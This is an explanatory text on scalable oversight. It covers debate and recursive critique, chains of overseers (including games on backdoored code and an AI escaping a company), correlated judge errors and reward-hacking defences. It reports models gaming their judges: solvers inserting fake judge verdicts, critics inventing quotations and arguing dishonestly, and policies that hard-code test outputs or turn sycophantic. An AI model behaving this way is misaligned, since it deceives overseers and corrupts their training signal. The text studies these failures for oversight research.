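The most common reply to the regress argument is that the next corrector doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its task is easier than the task one level down. A judge checking a long derivation can easily miss the one bad step, but if a critic points to that step, the judge only has to check a line or two.

### Why the next level might be easier

Suppose a solution has 40 steps, and a judge assesses each step correctly 98% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it assesses all 40 correctly only 45% of the time. If a critic always directs it to the most doubtful step, the judge has to get only that one right, which it does 98% of the time. The judge is as fallible on each step as before. According to this reply, then, every corrector still has some error, but the errors get smaller from one level to the next.

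Two proposals from 2018 built on this idea. Jan Leike and co-workers proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train assistants to help them evaluate a harder task, then use those evaluations to train the next system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge, and their replies can narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it directly. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trace both proposals to the principle that verifying is easier than generating. They add that models generate critiques too, so critiquing a critique should be easier still, and likewise at each further level.

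The principle works much better when a critic reports a mistake than when it reports none. If a critic claims that row 3 of a sudoku contains two fives, anyone can check that at a glance, but if it reports no mistakes, whoever reviews the critique has to check the whole grid.

The reply also depends on critics finding real faults and judges recognising invented ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states the first requirement as a condition: more capable debaters should lead to more accurate verdicts as long as their skill at refuting keeps pace with their skill at arguing.

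### Feedback at every level

The easier-task reply rests on the hope that some level will become easy enough to trust. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposed doing without a trusted level. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he starts from a version of the regress. Designers who can't write down a perfect objective can have a system learn one, but they then need a perfect objective for the learning, which is "the same problem one level up".

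Demski wants a system that treats feedback at every level as uncertain evidence. A person could tell it that an answer is bad, that the standard behind the answer is bad, or that it learned the standard in a bad way, and later evidence could overturn any of these corrections. People can give feedback at only a few levels, so the system would have to apply what it learned at one level to the others.

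Adding a supervisor to a system would leave the supervisor itself uncorrected. Suppose one part of the system proposes hypotheses, and a second part learns from human feedback which of them are harmful. Demski sees no reason to expect fewer harmful hypotheses in the second part than in the first, yet nobody can correct the second part. The same problem arises when one judge oversees another.

The proposal is still a list of requirements, without an algorithm that meets them or an experiment that tests them. Each hypothesis would have to include claims about how to evaluate hypotheses, including itself. Demski wrote in a comment under the post that how this should work "seems quite unclear". People also may not give better feedback on methods than on answers. For example, someone who can tell that a particular letter is rude may struggle to say what makes letters rude in general.

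### A critic that gains when the solver loses

The Google DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, tests the easier-task reply under real training pressure. One policy plays both the solver and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. A round of training works like this:

1. The solver reads a mathematics problem and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
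3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both can reason privately before they write, and the judge never sees that reasoning. The researchers update the policy in both roles and leave the judge unchanged. Kenton and colleagues explain in their blog post that, after training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate.

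The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. The researchers used the true answers to measure accuracy and to train one other policy for comparison.

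| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by using a judge in place of true answers. This share is rough because the 77.3% peak with true answers comes from one run. If the real peak were 75.9%, the same two-point gain would be about 66% of the gap. The researchers also warn that their statistics treat several answers to one problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

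How long the gain lasted matters more than its size. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth, and accuracy declined after its peak. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. In a task without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method whose accuracy falls soon afterwards is hard to use safely.

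Some of this durability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But when they paired solvers and critics from different points in training, the solver seemed to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through. Slow learning alone doesn't easily explain why accuracy did not collapse afterwards.

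Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not use the same exploits.

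A trick such as a fake verdict is rewarded only while the judge overlooks it, and the critic gets more reward when it points the trick out. The critic also keeps changing along with the solver. In preliminary runs, the policy did no better with a critic that did not learn than with no critic, and allowing draws didn't help either. However, Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment by Gould and co-workers that used best-of-n selection instead of training. In that experiment, adding a critic raised accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

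Two other attempts to make the judge's task easier did not make the judge harder to fool. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

### What the critic learned

In early runs without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer text and soon won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The judge was biased towards verbose critiques, much as reward models can be biased towards long answers.

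A critic that persuades the judge to reject almost every solution is useless. Suppose the judge alone accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so a correct solution earns 0.60 more on average. If the critic lowers those rates to 5% and 3%, the difference, known as the Youden index (J), falls to 0.02. The solver then earns almost nothing whatever it writes, and has little reason to prefer correct solutions.

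Capping the critic at 150 words or fewer prevented this by leaving it no room to be verbose. The cap is a blunt correction for length, applied to the critic instead of the answer. Runs with caps of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar dynamics and peak accuracy, so the exact limit mattered little within that range.

The critic still argued dishonestly under the word cap. According to Kenton and colleagues, it used bold type and capitals, and told the judge to reject solutions because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". It also pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, and quibbled about the wording of problems. At the 150-word limit it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. This resembles bias substitution, with emphasis replacing length, although the experiment doesn't show that the cap caused the change. The solver's accuracy nevertheless held up.

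The critic's reward mattered more than its instructions. In most runs the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved the same way as a critic instructed to argue against every solution. Reward could also override bad instructions. A solver instructed to give wrong answers started with much lower accuracy but recovered to a similar peak.

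Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. On this view, a critic that lies is acceptable if the solver still learns to write correct solutions. But the 150-word cap that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge also stops it from explaining a subtle error properly. It may be too short for long and difficult solutions, where a judge most needs help.

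A further experiment suggests that the judge limited what a critic could achieve. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, with the true answers available. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade.

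The debate rules may have made the judge's task unnecessarily hard. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer. So even after the critic had found a real mistake, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself, which removes much of the advantage of checking a single step.

The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its assessment. This judge was easily swayed, and the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique slowed the decline in the judge's verdicts and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. The solver's replies were also full of capitals and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. With the standard judge, adding the reply made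 no difference.

### Rising accuracy with a worsening judge

In a concurrent experiment by Wells and co-workers (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic misled the judge more. The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the problems came from the public MATH collection. With a much weaker Llama judge, solvers trained in debate became more accurate than a solver trained on the judge's approval alone. But the judge also increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn all of them in strong language. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree in the first and attack in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

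Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen policy could already solve most of the problems and assess most of the solutions, so its developers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The Gemini policy still had to learn both skills, and it could win more debates by learning them. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all of the policy's weights.

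Critique length may matter too. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, while the Gemini critic was limited to 150 words. Since the Gemini critic also overwhelmed its judge when it had no word limit, the two experiments may differ less than their headline results suggest. The results from Wells and co-workers are preliminary and come from a single random seed.

The solver could improve while its judge got worse because the judge's new errors were false rejections, which the solver could not exploit. Egashira and colleagues found the same asymmetry with verifiers, where policies kept learning even when most correct answers received no reward. A critic tends to replace false acceptances with false rejections, which helps the solver's training until the judge rejects so many solutions that hardly any signal remains.

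### Critiques of critiques

In both experiments, the chain ended with one critic and one judge. Wen and colleagues tested longer chains with 32 human annotators with bachelor's degrees. At the first level, an annotator answered a multiple-choice question. At the second, another annotator read two such answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and gave an answer. At the third, an annotator read two of these critiques, wrote a critique of them and gave an answer.

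Each level takes more work than the one before, because a critique of critiques first requires two answers and two critiques. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took about the same total effort. Each task had 64 questions, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
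|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

A critique of critiques was 12 to 24 points more accurate than a single answer, but only 0 to 4 points more accurate than a vote among critiques. One question is worth 1.6 points, so the advantage over the vote was less than three questions in every task. The critique of critiques was never less accurate than the vote, which is mildly encouraging, but most of its improvement over a single answer came from the extra work.

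The annotators also reported more confidence at the higher levels and usually worked faster. Their average time fell from 18 minutes to 10 in Chinese reading but rose slightly in mathematics. Wen and colleagues tried a fourth level on two tasks. It reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes of equal effort.

People can use a chain of critiques to check a model that is better at the task than they are. On harder mathematics questions, annotators alone scored 43.8% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. Annotators who read two of the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who read two of its critiques scored 70.3%. Adding another level lowered the score to 65.6%. Across two tasks and two models, this extra level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, by one to three questions each time.

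This test also leaves out the hardest cases for oversight. Wen and colleagues removed questions the model always got wrong, as well as those it always got right. If a model makes the same mistake every time, there is less to alert a person to the problem because its answers don't conflict.

Models did much worse than people at these tasks. In most settings, they had difficulty improving on their first answers with critiques or higher-order critiques. For two models, Wen and colleagues recorded how often each level reached the right answer, depending on whether the two inputs from the level below were right.

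| Model | Inputs | Critique | Critique of critiques | Next level up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 46.5% | 51.1% |
| | Both wrong | 13.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| | Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

If each level of critique were easier than the last, accuracy should rise from level to level when one input is right and the other wrong. Gemma's accuracy did rise, but only to about what it would get by picking one of the two at random, and Qwen's did not. When both inputs were wrong, neither model recovered often, and Gemma got worse at each level. A further critique therefore usually fails to correct an error that two critiques share.

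Both are small models from 2024, and stronger models may be better critics. Nobody trained a policy against any of these critiques. The human results show that people can use honest attempts at criticism, which is an easier test than the Gemini judge faced.

### Chains of overseers

A longer chain has more places to fail. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated how quickly the risk of failure accumulates in nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

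They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or resist an opponent. In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify a secret killer. In Debate, a judge decides between two opposing debaters. In Backdoor Code, the guard looks for a hidden malfunction in a program, and in Wargames, it tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company. The researchers rated each model in each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

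P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − guard's score) / 400))

They then estimated how these scores rise with a model's general ability, as measured by a public leaderboard. The chance that a chain succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, because one failure is enough to lose control.

The formula shows when intermediate overseers help. Suppose the final opponent is 400 points above the first guard in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's score in the game. The guard's head start is its advantage over an opponent of equal general ability.

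| Guard's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

The head start quantifies the claim that overseeing is easier than deceiving. Without a head start, each extra overseer lowers the chance of success. With a head start of 400 points, one intermediate overseer helps, but three are barely better than none. A very long chain of overseers fails even when each step is quite safe.

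Using the slopes they measured, Engels and colleagues estimated the best chain's chance of success across a 400-point gap as 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The chances were lower still for larger gaps. The Debate figure is much higher than the others, but it is close to the 50% that a judge would get by guessing.

The games also differed in who gained more from greater ability. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more than the guards because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

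These percentages don't translate directly into a Goodhart gap. The calculation counts each step as either a success or a complete failure, whereas a judge that misses some errors can still improve a policy. Engels and colleagues also played only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes the steps are independent. In a real chain, an overseer with a hidden flaw could pass it on to the model it helps to train. The opponents were also prompted to deceive, so the games provide little evidence of how well a model might deceive after being trained to.

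### Where the next level has turned out to be easier

The case for critics is strongest in mathematics with definite answers. There, critiques helped people more than first answers did, and a trained critic kept a weaker judge useful for longer. But the DeepMind result covers only one critic and one judge, and the critic was limited in what it could write.

Kenton and colleagues review experiments on questions about a long text, in which one or two rounds of debate between people did not make human judges significantly more accurate. Later work on such questions succeeded with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In experiments with language models, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and the results were more mixed without that advantage. Quotations give the judge information it lacks, so these results show the value of access to the text more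 than they show that arguments are easy to judge.

Without training, a critic seems to help only if it knows more than the judge. In one study that Kenton and colleagues cite, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The evidence on later turns is mixed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested code, logic and mathematics, and found that rebuttals gave no benefit beyond that of a solution and an opening critique. They should have helped if disputes became easier to settle as they narrowed. Later turns did help the weakened Gemini judge, however, and in the experiment by Gould and co-workers, a rebuttal raised accuracy further on ten programming problems.

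None of these experiments covers essays, advice or open-ended research, where developers most need a substitute for an answer key. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in these areas. Even for a single answer, some critiques may be easier to judge than the answer itself, while others may not. If a critic objects that the dose in some medical advice exceeds the legal maximum, a judge can look up the limit. But if the critic objects that the advice sounds too alarming, the judge needs the same sense of tone it would need without a critic.

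## Independent errors and fresh ground truth as ways to end the regress

In the regress argument, each new corrector fails in much the same way as the one before it. Developers can break that pattern by adding information the earlier correctors lacked, such as verdicts from a judge that makes different mistakes, or labels from outside the chain. They can also keep some evaluators out of training, so that the policy is never trained to score well with them.

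### What averaging removes

Suppose n judges score the same answer, each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average score then has a variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

The second term shrinks as developers add judges, but the first stays the same however many they add. Averaging removes the errors that judges make separately and keeps those they share. The number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable is

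effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine language models from seven developers. Three of the four tests covered natural language inference, where a judge decides, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. In these tests, a verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The fourth test used RewardBench, where the better answer in each pair is fixed in advance.

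| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge | Predicted accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

With a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 effective votes. But effective votes do not measure accuracy, and the panel was most accurate on RewardBench, where it had the fewest. The best single judge usually beat the panel, but a developer needs labels to identify it.

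All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Judges with independent errors would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Part of the correlation could come from questions that divide people too, where a judge's "error" may just be a minority reading. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among questions that divided people to a similar degree, and the correlation fell to 0.06. This test would not detect any questions that are hard for language models but not for people, though shared errors on those questions would be just as much of a problem for a developer who relies on the panel.

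### Where shared mistakes come from

Choosing judges from different companies, which is the usual advice, helped very little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions. Asking for written reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

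Other panels do somewhat better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with open weights were worth 3.51 independent votes. Two judges in the paper had the same training but different random seeds, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Judges that differ only in their seed are therefore less independent than judges built on different models. In repeated samples of 100 answer pairs, a statistical test that wrongly counted every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference 79% of the time, while one that counted each pair once found it 52% of the time.

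Researchers met the same limit earlier with ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that a policy could raise its score from one reward model without raising its score from another trained on the same data. An ensemble reduces errors that its members don't share. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining seed than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed. But neither kind stopped reward hacking, because some error patterns occurred in every member.

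Elliot Kim and co-workers compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one benchmark, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This overlap may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Its measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, counting two different wrong answers as disagreement.

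They also had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. This matters for training because a policy can raise its reward by adopting its judge's mistakes.

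When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models improved more on tasks where the two models differed more. A corrector weaker than the policy can therefore still help, provided it contains knowledge the policy lacks.

### Independent judges can still be fooled together

Judges whose errors are nearly uncorrelated on an audit may still make correlated errors once a policy is trained against them. Suppose each of nine judges approves any answer that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase is different for each judge. The phrases are rare in ordinary answers, so the judges' errors look independent. But a policy can put any five of the phrases in one answer and win a majority.

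How easily a policy learns to do this depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. If the reward is the average verdict, each phrase can add a ninth of a point, so the policy can learn the phrases one at a time. Under majority voting, a new phrase changes the reward only when the other eight judges are evenly split, which makes gradual learning harder. If all nine judges must approve, the policy needs a phrase for each judge that would otherwise reject its answer. But requiring unanimity also rejects more correct answers. Nine independent judges that each accept 90% of correct answers would unanimously accept only 39% of them.

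### Scoring judges against one another

If judges err in different ways, their disagreements can help identify which of them are reliable. The Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from these disagreements, without labels, and gives more weight to the judges that seem more accurate. It assumes that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Errors on Kohli's panel were not independent, and the method lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Its best result, on AlphaNLI, recovered about a tenth of the accuracy the panel had lost through correlated errors.

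Peer prediction uses agreement to encourage honest reports. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to reward people for honest ratings when nobody can check them. In a later version by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, two judges each assess many answers, and their score is

agreement on the same answer − agreement expected between verdicts on different answers

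Two judges that approve everything agree completely in both cases, so they score zero.

Suppose half of the answers are good and half are long, and that 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones are good. Each of two judges can recognise quality with 80% accuracy, and its errors don't depend on length or on the other judge. Either judge can also ignore quality and approve the long answers, which it can identify perfectly.

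| First judge reports | Second judge reports | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement on different answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Quality | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Length | Quality | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Length | Length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Peer prediction rewards honesty in the sense that if one judge reports quality, the other does best to report quality too. But both judges score far higher if they both report length instead. The guarantees assume that only quality links the two judges' verdicts and that the judges don't settle on something else they can both see. Surface markers violate the first assumption almost by definition, and language models trained on similar data might violate the second without communicating.

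Peer prediction can therefore expose a judge that guesses or approves everything. But no score computed from agreement alone, including peer prediction, can distinguish two judges that both reward quality from two that both reward long answers, so a developer needs at least some labels from outside the panel.

### Correcting a judge with a small labelled sample

Those labels need not cover every answer. Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap verdicts with a few trusted labels to estimate an average, such as the share of a policy's answers that are correct. The judge scores N answers. Experts label a further n answers at random from the same policy, and the judge scores those too. The estimate is

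average judge score on the N answers + average of (expert label − judge score) on the n answers

The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it. On average the result is right however bad the judge is.

Suppose a judge accepts 6,550 of 10,000 answers. Experts label another 400 answers and find 240 correct. The judge accepts 264 of those 400 (216 correct and 48 wrong). Its acceptance rate there is 66%, which is 6 points above the 60% that are correct, so the estimated share of correct answers among the 10,000 is 65.5% − 6% = 59.5%.

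The expert labels alone would have given 60%, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, a small gain for 10,000 extra verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an improved version that weights the two estimates to minimise the variance. In this example, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, so the 400 expert labels give the same precision as about 635 would on their own.

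*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. This is the same basic idea as the backward correction for noisy verifiers. The judge in the example accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the corrected estimate is (0.655 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 59.2%.

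All these methods correct an average without changing the verdicts on individual answers, so they suit the test that the sufficiency theorem requires but can't supply training rewards. The labeled answers also have to come from the policy under evaluation, because the judge's bias changes with the policy. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. A bias estimated on the weak generator's answers would have been badly wrong for the strong generator's.

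### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that the number of labels a judge can save depends only on the correlation between its verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited verdicts, n labels are worth n / (1 − correlation²) labels without the judge. They also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the judge's bias can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

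To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model and a judge each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The judge accepts the model's answer if it matches the judge's own.

| Overlap between the two sets of errors | Answers the judge rejects | What 500 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200, of which 100 are correct | 900 labels |
| Half, with the same wrong answers | 100, of which 50 are correct | about 620 labels |
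| Complete, with the same wrong answers | None | 500 labels |

Even in the best case, the judge rejects a correct answer for every wrong one it catches, because it makes as many mistakes as the model. Shared errors make it less useful still, and a judge that shares all the model's mistakes approves everything and is useless. The similarity that Goel and colleagues measured therefore increases the need for labels and makes panels less useful.

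High agreement between judge and experts doesn't remove the problem. A judge that agrees with the true verdict 90% of the time can still overrate or underrate a model by 10 points, so without further assumptions, only differences of more than 20 points between two models are certain to be real. Rankings can even reverse when questions have two possible answers and both models are right wherever the judge is right. The better model then scores lower, because the judge marks it wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong.

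In experiments on exam questions and chat comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that model judges reduced the number of graded answers needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Detecting a one-point change in accuracy takes about 20,000 graded answers per policy. A judge no better than the policies could at best halve that number, so someone would still have to grade at least 10,000 or so.

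### What counts as ground truth

Prediction-powered inference moves a judge's verdict towards the labels, whatever those labels are. Dorner and colleagues note that their results also apply when the cheap scores come from crowdworkers and the expensive ones from experts. Crowdworkers' labels can therefore serve as ground truth in one project and as a biased proxy in another.

Published ground truth sometimes comes from language models too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories used for testing, and a model calibrated to those experts scored the other 39. Kohli chose the original RewardBench over RewardBench 2 because some of the newer benchmark's labels depend on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. Using those labels to test judges from the same families would have been circular.

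Human raters can favor the same surface marker as the judge. Suppose raters approve every correct answer and 20% of wrong answers that sound confident, but reject all wrong answers that are hedged. Before a correction, a policy is wrong 40% of the time, and a quarter of its wrong answers sound confident. Afterwards it is wrong 42% of the time and always sounds confident. The raters' approval rate rises from 62% to about 66%, even though the policy has become less accurate.

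| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 58% |
| Wrong answers that annotators approve | 2% | 8.4% |
| Answers that annotators approve | 62% | 66.4% |

The labels show a gain of 4.4 points where there was a loss of 2. Collecting more labels makes the wrong figure more precise, and averaging over more annotators does not help because they all share the same weakness. Training can also create such a weakness. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made a policy better at convincing human evaluators without making it better at the task, so the evaluators approved wrong answers more often.

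People on a panel do seem to judge more independently of one another than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But the estimate used the majority view of the same annotators as the correct answer, so a preference that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

A workable test is whether the labels would change if only the marker changed. Labels that come from running a program or looking up a legal maximum dose pass, because neither procedure depends on the answer's tone. For human ratings, a developer can show annotators two versions of an answer that differ only in confidence and see whether the ratings change. If they do, the labels can't reliably show whether confidence has replaced length as the credited marker, though they may still show whether the answers address the question.

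This standard covers one marker at a time and doesn't cover markers that nobody has thought of. It also can't settle cases where experts disagree about quality itself, as the psychiatrists did. But the labels can contain errors, as long as those errors are unrelated to the marker being tested.

### Relabelling the policy's new answers

Since a judge's bias changes with the policy, developers can also relabel and retrain in rounds, as Wolf and colleagues did with their gold model. They compared different ways to run the rounds, which helps explain why the procedure works and when it fails.

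Each round produced labels for 1,000 new pairs of answers. Training the reward model on all the pairs so far helped most clearly when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from its start. But by the fourth round, that reward model had four times as much data as the first, so some of the improvement came from having more data. The researchers also trained reward models on only the latest 1,000 pairs. These did less well but still clearly beat the first round's model and prevented the collapse at large distances, so fresh labels help even when the amount of data stays the same.

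Combining the reward models from successive rounds worked less well than combining the data from those rounds. With small reward models, averaging the scores from all rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest model alone. With models about twice the size, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one nearly matched the results from pooled data by the fourth round.

The starting policy also mattered. Policies that restarted from the original model in each round avoided most of the damage but lost what they had learned in earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round kept its exploits. They did not recover after overoptimising a second time, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but it also failed in the runs that had gone most wrong.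 A better reward model doesn't automatically undo what a policy learned from a worse one, partly because long training leaves little variety in the policy's answers to select from.

Average scores made the rounds look more successful than they were. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which show differences among the highest-scoring answers that an average can hide. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had changed enough from its starting point.

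Relabelling also moves the proxy only towards the gold model that supplies the labels. If that model credits confidence, more rounds will train the proxy to reproduce that bias more accurately.

### Training an opponent to find exploits first

Relabelling deals with an exploit after the policy has found it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for exploits in advance by training two extra models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker learns to write answers that get high scores without being detected, and the Auditor learns to detect them. The Hacker maximises

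s(x, y) + λ × log A(x, y) − KL penalty

where s is the reward model's score and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine.

The Auditor reads the reward model's internal representation of the answer. It learns what genuine answers look like from the preferred answers in the original comparisons. It learns what exploits look like from Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but don't differ from the rejected answer in the same ways the preferred answer does. It also stores exploits it once missed, so that it doesn't forget them as the Hacker changes tactics.

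The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

s(x, y) × A(x, y)^γ

With γ = 2, an answer with a score of 0.9 and an A of 0.89 receives a reward of 0.71, while an exploit with the same score and an A of 0.21 receives 0.04. Those values of A are the averages for genuine and exploitative answers in a test where the reward model gave both groups nearly the same score. The rule works only with positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

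These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. Code gaming means passing the visible tests with tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Source of the reward | Sycophancy | Answer length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
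| Reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The ensemble removed 53% of the rise in sycophancy and 31% of the rise in code gaming, while the Auditor removed 93% and 73%. The answers remained useful. Helpfulness was 78.6 with the Auditor and 79.2 with the ordinary reward, and the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. Two other base models gave similar results. In terms of the toy recurrence, the Auditor left a much smaller share of these exploits in place than the ensemble did.

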